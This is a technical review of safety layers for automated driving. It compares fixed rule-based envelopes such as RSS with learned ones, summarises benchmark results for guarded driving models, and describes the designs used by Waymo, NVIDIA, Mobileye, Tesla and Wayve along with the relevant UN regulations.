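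In a separate test on the full benchmark, adding the learned escapes to a version that could only fall back on a cautious manoeuvre raised the share of routes completed from 74.0% to 83.4%, but it also raised collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. With perfect information about the scene from the simulator, completion rose to 90.3%, but collisions fell only to 0.110 per route. The fixed checks therefore do not guarantee safety. Choosing an escape can also take the model seconds, which is too long in an emergency.

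### The case for each side

The main argument for a fixed envelope is that engineers can state its guarantee before the car drives. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenes, starts from RSS because RSS distances are "analytically checkable". The paper considers the caution in RSS desirable for guarantees on the road but a hindrance when searching for difficult scenes. Learned envelopes can have proofs too, but these usually depend on assumptions nobody can check in advance, such as that the next driver will stay within the limits learned so far.

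A fixed envelope is also easier to audit than some learned ones. An inspector can compare an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s² with brake tests. The responsibility shares in Cosner and colleagues' layer come from a neural network that processes a picture of the scene, and no single number in that network corresponds to an assumption. But Yang and colleagues' learned envelope, an ellipse of a driver's accelerations, would be as easy to read as an RSS parameter.

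A distance rule works for any object that the sensors detect, even if nothing like it was in the training data. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurances of their learned condition no longer hold if a driver breaks it, and they suggest adding a detector for unusual events. The collisions in the test without the estimate of $\beta$ show how important such a detector is.

The argument for a learned envelope is that a worst-case one fits real traffic badly. Almost 44% of the recorded human driving in Boston violated the worst-case condition, so a layer that enforced it would often intervene in ordinary driving and risk braking suddenly or getting the car stuck. A stricter envelope also doesn't always make the car safer overall. In that study, the car spent the most time off the road when it used the worst-case layer.

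The evidence for fewer interventions is stronger than the evidence for fewer collisions. Most of the tests had too few collisions to detect a difference, and the largest test, by Cao, Xu and colleagues, changed both the trigger and the escape manoeuvre. The distinction between fixed and learned is also less clear than the terms suggest. The fixed margin that did well in the cruise-control study had been tuned on data, and researchers have fitted RSS parameters to recorded traffic. A fixed envelope can benefit from data as long as the fitting ends before the car is on the road, while engineers can still check the result.

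### Putting a fixed limit around a learned envelope

Designers can let an envelope adapt within fixed limits. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the follower can brake at 6 m/s² without delay. The layer learns how hard the leader is likely to brake, but engineers restrict its estimate to between 7 and 10 m/s², so the required gap varies between 4.8 and 13.3 m. Even if the estimate is wrong, the layer will never allow a gap below 4.8 m. But a leader braking at 8 m/s² requires a gap of 8.3 m, so the 4.8 m minimum guarantees safety only if the leader brakes no harder than 7 m/s².

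Which error the limit prevents also matters. In the 2020 safeguard, the RSS distance prevents needless interventions at long range but does not force the layer to act at short range. If the learned estimate is too optimistic, the layer can leave the policy in control at a gap where RSS would require braking, so the combination loses the RSS guarantee even though it uses the RSS formula. In the cruise-control layer, by contrast, the margin can grow when predictions are poor but cannot shrink below its starting value, so updating it can only make the layer more cautious.

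Tian and colleagues' layer can always return to the full worst-case tube, but it may do so too late. When another driver behaves unexpectedly and the tube suddenly grows, the car may already be inside it. No command is then certain to prevent a collision if the other driver acts in the worst possible way.

A safer arrangement uses learning only to choose among commands that the fixed envelope already allows. An ordinary barrier layer makes the smallest correction it can now, even if that makes a large one necessary later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate how much correction will be needed later, and uses that estimate when choosing the current correction. In 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, this reduced average intervention effort by about 50% compared with an ordinary barrier layer, and three separately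 trained networks gave consistent results.

Because the barrier condition stays in force, a bad estimate can make the corrections larger than necessary but cannot make the layer accept a command that violates the condition. The safety proof still depends on its other assumptions, including an accurate model of the vehicle. The method also cannot permit anything that the fixed envelope forbids, so if the envelope is too cautious to let a car merge, the network can only make the intervention smoother.

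## What happens to a learned driver when a safety layer is added?

A trained driving model is harder to improve than the simple controllers in most of the earlier tests, because it already avoids most crashes. On Fail2Drive, SparseDriveV2 completed fewer routes with an RSS layer than without one.

### Five rules around TransFuser v6

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) had more success on the same benchmark in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. They put a rule-based guard around TransFuser v6 without retraining it. TransFuser v6 learned by imitation to plan a path and a speed from camera, lidar and radar data. The guard uses the detected objects, overhead map of the scene, radar returns and planned path that the model already has.

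Four of the guard's rules limit how much the car may accelerate or set how hard it must brake. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, and pedestrians who are in the car's way or about to be. The fifth rule narrows the allowed steering range as speed rises, so the tyres keep their grip.

The red-light rule shows how a rule becomes a limit on the command. It calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line and compares it with the current speed $v$:

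$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2bd}, \qquad u \le \frac{v_{\text{stop}} - v}{v_c}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the line minus a buffer, $b$ is the assumed braking rate, and the constant $v_c$ sets how sharply the rule responds. The command $u$ runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle. Suppose $d$ is 30 m, $b$ is 6 m/s² and $v_c$ is 5 m/s. The car could stop in that distance from 19 m/s, so at 20 m/s the rule requires braking at about a fifth of full strength. Because the braking starts this gently, the assumed rate must be well below what the brakes can deliver.

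The guard applies the command closest to the model's among those that respect all five limits. Each limit applies to either acceleration or steering, so in practice the guard caps the two separately.

A safety layer that reacts to anything in a fixed box ahead will brake for cars parked at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends, even when the car would not hit them. The guard's obstacle rule avoids this by counting only obstacles in a corridor around the planned path. When the path swerves around an obstacle, the corridor narrows and the guard lets the model drive past. This may be why the guard did better than the RSS layer added to SparseDriveV2, although the two tests used different models.

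| TransFuser v6 on Fail2Drive | Driving score | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes, model alone | 90.2 | 93.3% |
| Familiar routes, with guard | 86.7 | 92.3% |
| Altered routes, model alone | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| Altered routes, with guard | 80.0 | 81.3% |

The benchmark runs each of the 100 altered routes three times, so the guard turned about 32 of 300 runs from failures into successes. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The drop in vehicle collisions is small enough to be chance. The scores for the model alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so differences between the two teams' runs could explain part of the gain.

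On familiar routes, the guard mostly hindered the learned driver. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues expected this, because a guard that can only forbid commands cannot improve driving that is already safe. On Bench2Drive, another benchmark of mostly familiar situations, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

### Why the driving score barely moved

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects on the altered routes, but the driving score rose by only half a point. The score is the share of the route the car completes, reduced for every infraction, including driving too slowly. With the guard, the share of routes with a minimum-speed infraction rose from 72.3% to 92.0%, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

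These changes can cancel out in the average score. Suppose a car without a guard drives ten routes, crashes on three, and scores 60 on each of those and 100 on the rest, for an average of 88. With a guard, it never crashes, but it gets stuck on one route and scores 40, and it loses 6 points for slowness on each of the other nine, for an average of 88.6. The average hardly changes, although the success rate rises from 70% to 90%.

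The success rate has the opposite weakness because it doesn't penalize slow driving. With the guard, 92% of routes had a minimum-speed infraction and 81% counted as successes, so at least 73% had the infraction and still counted as successes. A car can hold up traffic on most of its routes and have a high success rate. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome, which would mean reporting them separately.

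### SafetyNet in San Francisco

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that learned from 300 hours of human driving and a rule-based layer that checks each trajectory the planner produces. Level 5, a self-driving division of Toyota's Woven Planet, tested the combination on public roads.

The layer first checks that the car can follow the trajectory without exceeding limits on acceleration, steering and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It then checks whether the car would run a stop sign or a red light, take another driver's right of way, or leave the road. Finally, it compares the trajectory with the predicted positions of other road users to check that distance, time-to-collision and headway meet minimum values.

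If the planner's trajectory fails any check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some hold a steady speed, some keep a distance from the car ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The layer runs the same checks on these alternatives. Of those that pass, it chooses the one closest to the planner's trajectory.

The system was tested in simulations based on 80 hours of recorded driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, except that they could brake to avoid the car.

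| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

A collision here includes coming within 5 cm of a road edge, and plans that left the road were among the most common reasons for an override. Passiveness, defined as falling behind the recorded driver while travelling at least 5 m/s slower, rose by 29.5%. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92%, probably because the layer rejects jerky plans as well as dangerous ones. Collisions stayed close to zero even with planners that were trained on less than 50 hours of driving and were unstable without the layer.

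In one of the remaining failures, the layer had accepted a plan that took the car close to the dividing line. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and none of the layer's alternatives left a comfortable gap. SafetyNet can accept such a plan because it checks plans against the most likely movements of other vehicles and does not require the car to have an escape from wherever the plan leads. The Munich group's layer requires an escape, but it must plan for every legal movement of other vehicles.

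The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rates, a 150-mile drive would have about 14 collisions without the layer and 0.7 with it. The drive therefore showed that the system could handle real streets, but it was far too short to measure the system's collision rate.

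### What perception leaves out

The TransFuser guard stopped for the printed wall in the Fail2Drive tests, which a safety layer that shares the policy's perception can miss. In addition to camera-based detections, the guard uses radar to check for any solid object on the planned path. The wall reflected radar even though the model mistook it for open road. Limiting the radar check to a corridor around the path keeps the guard from braking for every signpost and railing beside the road.

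Radar does not help with a hazard that reflects nothing, such as the edge of the road. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) describes this problem with a camera-only model in the AlpaSim challenge, a simulated driving competition. Each scene lasts five seconds and scores zero if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the car gets compared with the human driver.

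| Results on 3,625 scenes | Scenes with a collision or road exit | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 103 | 0.936 |
| With basic checks | 90 | 0.924 |
| With a second path planner added | 57 | 0.933 |
| Full system | 45 | 0.957 |

The basic checks stop the car behind other road users, keep it stopped until the vehicle ahead has left, and move its path away from areas the model's map marks as off-road. They prevented few of the failures because, in most of them, the car left the road by a few decimetres where the map wrongly showed road. In one set of 113 road exits, the road-edge check acted in only 27.

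The team therefore retrained a copy of the model's path planner, penalizing any path that brought the car within 15 cm of the true road edge, which they took from a detailed map. The car does not need that map when it drives. This second planner accounts for most of the drop in failures, so better plans helped more than checking the original ones. Collisions fell only from 11 to 7.

The team had used these scenes to select parts of the system, which could make the results look better than they should. On 1,000 hidden test scenes, the distance between incidents still rose from 0.83 km to 2.28 km, and a lighter version of the system won its track of the challenge. The map that the layer uses does not include cyclists, among other gaps.

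Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, found a similar pattern with a model called DiffusionDrive. They added penalties for unsafe paths during training. At run time, their system compared the model's preferred path with slight variations of it and with the model's second and third choices, then picked the safest. In 12,146 test scenes, the number of complete failures fell from 653 to 340. Road exits fell from 448 to 154, but the collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3 out of 100. The system had a road map at run time but had to predict where other road users would go, which may explain the difference. The published results do not separate the effect of training from the effect of the run-time choice.

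### When stopping is the wrong answer

Even with perfect perception, a safety layer needs a better plan to replace the policy's. In one of the TransFuser tests, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard prevented a crash by stopping the car, but it could not find another route, and the car ran out of time. SafetyNet can choose from its own alternatives, but these all follow the lane, so they cannot take the car around a blocked road.

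Stopping can also be dangerous. In 76 of the AlpaSim scenes, a vehicle hit the car from behind while the layer was holding it at a standstill. Shu and colleagues then let the car creep forward by up to 3.5 m when a separate camera-based detector reported at least 8 m of free road, which reduced the number of these scenes to 39. The vehicles behind were replaying recorded movements and could not brake. Real drivers would have avoided many of these collisions, although they also expect a car to move off when the road is clear.

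A safety layer can sometimes prevent a collision by speeding the car up. Guan and Li give an example from recorded city traffic in which a car approaches a red light and a vehicle at the side stops to let it pass. The learned policy keeps slowing the car down, the other vehicle sets off, and the two collide. Their layer, which adds a learned correction to the policy's trajectory, intervened three times for less than a second each. It raised the car's speed from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s, which a layer that can only brake could not have done, and the car got through with 53 cm to spare. Without either of the first two corrections, it crashed. The other vehicle could not react to the change, so the outcome might have been different on a real street.

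### A gentler alternative to emergency braking

When braking is the right response, starting earlier makes it less abrupt. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compared two safety layers for a simulated car that parks itself while pedestrians walk around the car park. The policy had learned to follow a given path by reinforcement learning. One layer was a conventional emergency brake triggered by time-to-collision. The other was a probabilistic shield, which estimates the chance of avoiding a crash over the next $k$ steps. It allows command $a$ in state $s$ if

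$$P_{\max}(\text{no crash} \mid s, a) \ge \lambda\, P_{\max}(\text{no crash} \mid s).$$

Both sides of the comparison assume the best possible driving after the current command. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.95. If the best command gives a 99% chance of avoiding a crash, the shield allows any command that gives at least 94%. If the best chance is only 60%, the threshold falls to 57%. Because the threshold is always a fraction of the best chance, at least one command always passes.

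To estimate these chances, Cano Córdoba built a model of the car from a detailed simulation of a real vehicle and assumed that pedestrians move at random, children more erratically than adults. The computer worked out the safe commands in advance and stored them in a table.

| Average over 20 arrangements of pedestrians | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | none |
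| Use of brake pedal, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |
| Distance from pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Distance from goal | 13.2 m | 14.2 m | 12.8 m |

With the shield alone, the car braked less and moved more smoothly while keeping about the same distance from pedestrians. With both layers, it braked most heavily and made the least progress, so a second layer can make a car more cautious without keeping it further from pedestrians. The results varied widely between set-ups, and some differences could be due to chance. The thesis does not report collision counts for the three set-ups.

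The shield also checks each pedestrian separately and allows only the commands that are safe for all of them. Avoiding one pedestrian could require accelerating while avoiding another requires braking, which would leave no allowed command. This never happened in the tests, where hard braking at low speed was usually safe for everyone.

### Should the policy train with the layer switched on?

All the layers from TransFuser's guard to the parking shield were added to policies trained without them. The alternative is to apply the layer's corrections during training so that the policy can adapt to them.

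Guan and Li compared their safety layer with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that retraining can make a policy much less safe. The original policy drove unsafely in 244 of 1,708 scenes. Their layer made 117 of those safe and 13 others unsafe, leaving 140 unsafe scenes. Retraining the whole policy on the same kind of data made 111 unsafe scenes safe but 593 safe ones unsafe, leaving 726. The training data came only from scenes in which the original policy had failed, and no layer was active during retraining. The result is a good argument for leaving a competent policy alone, but it does not show what happens when a policy trains with a layer.

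A theorem addresses that question directly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect layer $\phi$ that enforces the maximal safe set. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the commands that are certain to keep the car in that set. The layer passes these unchanged and replaces every other command with one of them. A policy that trains through the layer collects a reward $r$ for the command that the car actually carries out. The best total it can achieve satisfies

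$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big\{ r\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\},$$

where $A$ contains all commands, $s'$ is the state that follows $\phi(s,a)$, and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. If $a$ runs through all possible commands, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big\},$$

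which describes the best policy that never leaves the safe set. Each equation has only one solution, so the two totals are equal. In the long run, then, training with the layer costs nothing compared with the best safe policy. The car also stays safe throughout training, and any learning algorithm that would converge without the layer still converges with it, given the same technical conditions.

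The proof assumes that training starts in safe states, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the layer nor the way the world responds to a command changes over time. A layer that adjusts its threshold during the drive breaks the last assumption, and other drivers who change their habits may break it too. The theorem's least realistic assumption is a perfect layer, since nobody can compute the maximal safe set for traffic. With a more cautious layer, the same argument shows only that the policy can become the best among those the layer permits. For example, the policy cannot learn to merge into a busy road if the layer forbids it.

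Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. With a layer that simulated its fallback before accepting each command, the robot never hit anything during training. Its final rewards matched or exceeded those of robots trained without a layer. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning, whereas SafetyNet's planner and TransFuser v6 learned by imitation. Recorded human driving contains no corrections from a safety layer, so exposing such models to corrections would require further training in simulation.

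### Policies that lean on the layer

The theorem covers the policy and the layer together, so the policy may be dangerous without the layer. If the layer replaces two different unsafe proposals with the same safe command, both receive the same reward, which is no lower than the reward for proposing the safe command directly. Training therefore does not discourage unsafe proposals.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. To discourage unsafe proposals, they subtracted a penalty for each correction,

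$$r - \alpha\, \|u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{applied}}\|^2,$$

and tried several values of $\alpha$. The highest possible score for following the path was 250.

| How the policy trained | Score with the layer | Score without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| With the layer, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With the layer, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With the layer, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

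The policy trained with $\alpha = 1$ scored best with the layer but could barely fly the path without it. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 removed most of this dependence and lowered the score by only 3.4 points, though the scores without the layer varied a lot. Every version still broke the limits without the layer, so the penalty made the policies more competent on their own but not safe.

Training with the layer also reduced chattering between the policy and the layer. With $\alpha = 10$, the policy's commands changed less than a quarter as fast as those of the policy trained without a layer. On a real drone, the best policy trained with the layer scored 316.1, compared with 263.5 for one trained without it. But a simple penalty achieved most of that gain, as a policy that trained without the layer and lost points for breaking the limits scored 311.7.

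Two recent robotics methods also keep the layer on during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same layer in training and in operation, because the policy then learns to avoid needless overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the policy's reward so that safety does not compete with the task. The drone results suggest that a policy trained this way could depend heavily on its layer.

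A driving policy's dependence on the safety layer matters because engineers would like the two to be separate defences. Suppose the layer misses one unsafe proposal in a hundred. If the policy makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 miles, the layer misses one every 100,000 miles. If the policy has learned to rely on the layer and makes one every mile, the layer misses one every 100 miles. Training with the layer also makes the layer harder to change, because a policy that has adapted to one safety envelope may behave differently under another. Engineers who update the layer would have to retest the policy and might have to retrain it.

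## What safety layers do road vehicles use today?

Waymo and NVIDIA say a separate system checks the output of their learned driving policies. Mobileye limits its driving software with RSS, while Tesla and Wayve rely more on the learned model. Regulators mostly leave the choice to the companies, and almost nothing is public about how often these layers intervene.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every trajectory its driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory violates a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

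Waymo uses a separate safety layer because it is hard to tell how a model that turns raw images directly into steering commands reaches its decisions. The company calls this layer non-negotiable for expanding Level 4 driving, in which the car needs no human supervision in a set area and under set conditions.

Waymo's safety layer is hard to classify as fixed or learned. Its physical limits suggest fixed rules, but Waymo calls the layer AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The learned part might interpret traffic law in unusual scenes, or it might estimate collision risk, which would be harder to audit.

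In its description of the layer, Waymo gives no thresholds and doesn't explain what the car does after a rejection. It also doesn't specify whether the layer has its own perception or relies on the driving software's and so could miss the same things. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures shapes directly and should detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

A layer that checks traffic law can in principle catch errors that a collision check would allow, such as entering an empty closed lane. Waymo's recalls in June and November 2026 involved this error, so some violations got past whatever checks the cars had. A rule against entering closed lanes works only if the software recognises the closure.

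Waymo also has an AI "Critic" that searches road and simulation data for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. It helps engineers improve the driving system but is separate from the onboard layer that can stop a bad plan.

### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two driving systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end model does most of the driving, and a classical safety stack adds redundancy and guardrails. A classical stack has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so engineers can inspect each step. The CLA's system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible.

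The end-to-end side uses Alpamayo, a family of models that produce a trajectory and an explanation of it in words. Ksenia Se, a technology writer who rode in the car and interviewed NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani, says the openly available Alpamayo models are not a complete driving system. They are used partly to train the smaller models that run in cars.

NVIDIA's managers have given different accounts of how the car chooses between the two systems. In January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when the evaluator is confident that the model can handle the situation safely (transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, 2026). Otherwise, the classical stack takes over.

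In RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Sarah Tariq, who runs NVIDIA's driving software, says the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's rather than the classical stack's. Kani's example instead gives the classical stack a veto. If the model saw a gap and started to turn right at a red light where this is illegal, the classical stack would block the turn.

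One car could use all of these mechanisms, but each has a different weakness. A confidence switch misses errors when the evaluator's confidence is high. A contest between paths has to weigh safety against comfort. If one path brakes hard and stops 3 m behind a double-parked van, and the other passes it smoothly with 1 m to spare, the choice depends on weights that NVIDIA has not disclosed. A veto blocks only the actions that somebody thought to forbid.

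A May 2025 NVIDIA product brief includes a diagram with a "Validated E2E Plan" and a "Fallback Plan". The diagram also has the labels "Safety Guardrails" and "Anomalies and Uncertainty", which suggests that either a broken rule or an unfamiliar scene can trigger the fallback. The brief gives no thresholds. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to behave within defined bounds, which is much closer to a fixed envelope than Waymo's description.

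Huang justifies the second system by arguing that nobody can know a learned driver is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". NVIDIA therefore spent six or seven years building a stack whose decisions engineers can trace. Se adds that carmakers want to set different rules for different regions and regulators want evidence they can follow.

Because the classical stack can drive the car itself, it has more options than a guard that can only limit commands, such as the one around TransFuser v6. It also has its own perception, and NVIDIA says the pairing provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But the CLA has no lidar, and a fault that affects the cameras could cause errors in both systems at once.

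When the evaluator has low confidence in the model, the car can do only what the classical stack can handle. Huang calls that stack simpler and safer, so it presumably handles fewer situations well. During the ride in San Francisco, Se noticed some braking for no reason, brief hesitation and overly polite driving, but a passenger cannot tell which of the two systems caused them.

NVIDIA plans the same pairing for the next S-Class, a car built for Level 4. The fallback will matter more because that car cannot rely on a driver to take over.

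### Is the Safety Force Field still in use?

NVIDIA originally presented the Safety Force Field as a supervisor for any driver, human or automated. In *DRIVE Labs*, Ng describes it as software that double-checks the chosen controls in real time, then vetoes and corrects unsafe ones. It was later a module in version 3.5 of NVIDIA's DriveWorks developer kit, and its *Safety Force Field Workflow* there carries the label "For Test and Development only".

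Spyrosoft, an engineering company that sells integration work on NVIDIA's platform, says the Safety Force Field is still the last override before a command reaches the actuators. It says both driving systems propose trajectories, an arbiter picks one, and the Safety Force Field overrides anything that would breach its envelope.

NVIDIA's recent documents do not confirm this. Its 2025 safety report covers redundancy, standards and fallback strategies, but neither that report nor its June 2026 account of the guardrails names the Safety Force Field. Some form of it may well still be in the classical stack. But the collision-avoidance proof applies only if the car enforces the claimed sets on every command, and a general statement about guardrails does not show that it does.

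*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes a current use for computed safe sets outside the car. It uses "Safety Zones" based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to work out which obstacles matter to a driving task. The calculation runs when engineers analyse simulated drives, so it doesn't have to finish within a control cycle. The analysis tools deliberately flag too much, and people then remove the false alarms in a review that a safety layer in a moving car couldn't wait for.

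### Mobileye's division of labour

Mobileye still uses RSS to limit its planning software. Its 2024 account of its safety architecture separates errors of judgement from errors of perception. RSS addresses errors of judgement by restricting manoeuvres, whatever method proposed them. It cannot help when the car is wrong about where things are, so Mobileye uses redundant systems for perception.

In an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, a primary system produces a result, such as the position of the lane. A guardian checks whether that result is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the result from a fallback system. The final result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, the combination would fail about three times in a million. In practice, failures are not fully independent, because heavy rain or low sun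 can affect several systems at once.

Mobileye keeps explicit rules so that regulators can set the parameters and engineers can then show that the planner complies with them, the same reason it gave in 2017.

### The case for trusting the model

Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a neural network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which reached customers in 2024. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, said in October 2025 that one reason was that it is hard to write rules for small trade-offs. A driver approaching a large puddle can drive through it or briefly use the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on visibility, traffic and the depth of the water.

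Elluswamy also objects to the boundary between perception and planning, where a conventional perception module passes on a list of objects and loses hints about what they are likely to do. Se similarly argues that the planner in a modular system receives a cleaned-up version of an ambiguous scene. A rule-based safety layer that works from an object list is missing the same details, and may override a model that has better information.

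Tesla disputes that an end-to-end model has to be a black box. Elluswamy says engineers can have the network produce intermediate outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and inspect them. These outputs help engineers diagnose mistakes but do not prevent them. Tesla's cars have automatic emergency braking, but the company's case for its driving software relies mostly on fleet data and testing, not on a published safety envelope.

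Wayve, a British developer, also builds its driving system around one end-to-end model. It argues that detailed maps and hand-written rules take too much work to adapt to each new city and vehicle, whereas a model can carry over what it has learned. Spyrosoft lists a planned Nissan robotaxi that combines Wayve's software with NVIDIA's hardware platform. It is unclear what would check Wayve's model in that car, because a car can use NVIDIA's platform without running NVIDIA's classical stack.

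The Fail2Drive results partly support both sides. The guard around TransFuser v6 made driving slightly worse on familiar routes, which is consistent with Tesla's argument, but it prevented many failures on altered routes, which is the reason Waymo and NVIDIA give for a second system. Fleet data come mostly from familiar driving, so a guard's drawbacks are easier to see in them than its benefits.

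### IEEE 2846 and assumptions about other drivers

The engineering standard closest to RSS is IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It lists the behaviour of other road users that a safety model should treat as reasonably foreseeable. When one car follows another, this includes how hard the car in front might brake. Other situations call for limits on sideways movement, acceleration or response time.

IEEE 2846 leaves parameter values to the developer, including the maximum braking rate assumed for the leading vehicle. In the earlier example at 25 m/s, raising that rate from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the safe gap from 58.2 to 66.0 m. Two companies can therefore both follow the standard and enforce noticeably different safety envelopes.

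The standard does not prescribe RSS or any other formula. Its approach also suits a learned envelope if the developer can state the range of behaviour the envelope assumes.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. Its original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, sets some fixed limits. At 60 km/h, the car must keep a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m. With the parameters used earlier, RSS would require 30.2 m if the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and 17.2 m if it brakes at 6 m/s².

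The regulation is more lenient than RSS about short gaps. If another car cuts in, the automated car must restore the distance at the next opportunity, but without braking harshly unless there is an emergency. This keeps the safety layer from braking every time a car cuts in.

The original version also defines which cut-ins the car must survive. Let $v_{\text{rel}}$ be the speed in m/s at which the car is closing on the slower vehicle that cuts in. The car has to avoid a collision if the time-to-collision, when that vehicle enters the lane, satisfies

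$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35.$$

Multiplying by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives a distance, $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12 + 0.35\,v_{\text{rel}}$. This is the stopping distance for braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay, calculated from the closing speed instead of the car's own speed. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car must avoid a collision if the initial gap is more than 11.8 m. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

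For harder cases, the regulation's guidance compares the car with a model of a careful and competent human driver. The automated car should avoid any crash that the model driver could have avoided. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774 g. When closing on another car at 10 m/s, the model driver would lose about 21 m of the gap before matching the other car's speed.

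A later version, which allows speeds up to 130 km/h, adds a second model driver. This model rates danger on a continuous scale and brakes gently before a situation becomes critical, much as a barrier layer does. The first model reacts only after it has detected a risk, so the two models can give different results for which crashes were avoidable.

Apart from the following distance, these formulas are used to judge how the complete car performs, whatever software it runs. A car with a learned safety layer could therefore pass if it does at least as well as the model driver.

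### The UN regulation on automated driving

The UN regulation on automated driving systems extends beyond motorway lane-keeping to vehicles such as robotaxis. It requires them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Authorities audit the company's safety management and test the vehicle. Once its vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report problems.

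The UN's vehicle forum scheduled its vote on the regulation for June 2026. New UN regulations take effect no sooner than six months after the UN notifies member countries, so this one was not yet in force at the start of December. The forum prepared a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China, which do not use the UN approval system.

The regulation does not prescribe a fixed envelope or rule out a learned one. Companies can therefore propose very different designs, but they face the difficult task of justifying them in the safety case. Waymo would have to explain why its AI-based layer catches errors that its AI driver makes. A company without a separate layer would need stronger evidence that the driver itself is safe.

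### What the public can find out about interventions

Research projects provide the clearest intervention rates. SafetyNet's layer was in control for about 7.9% of its San Francisco test, and the Munich layer would have issued a rejection in 1.64% of its checks during one recorded drive. For commercial cars, the nearest equivalent is Tariq's remark that the AI's path is usually chosen. "Usually" could mean 60% or 99.9% of the time, and the remark covers choices made for comfort as well as safety.

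In heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, the system handled three situations imperfectly in a 45-minute test drive, none of them dangerous. Mercedes' head of active safety, Christoph von Hugo, said that it made the correct decision 90% of the time in a Stuttgart test. Both figures describe the complete system almost a year before its planned release, and do not show how often the classical stack corrected the model.

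Topan and colleagues give illustrative target rates. One allows emergency braking to trigger without cause at high speed once in 10,000 hours. For somebody who drives an hour a day, that is about once in 27 years, but a million such cars would brake without cause about 100 times a day. Another, for Level 2 driving through junctions, allows one serious traffic conflict per 20,000 hours that drivers could not generally control.

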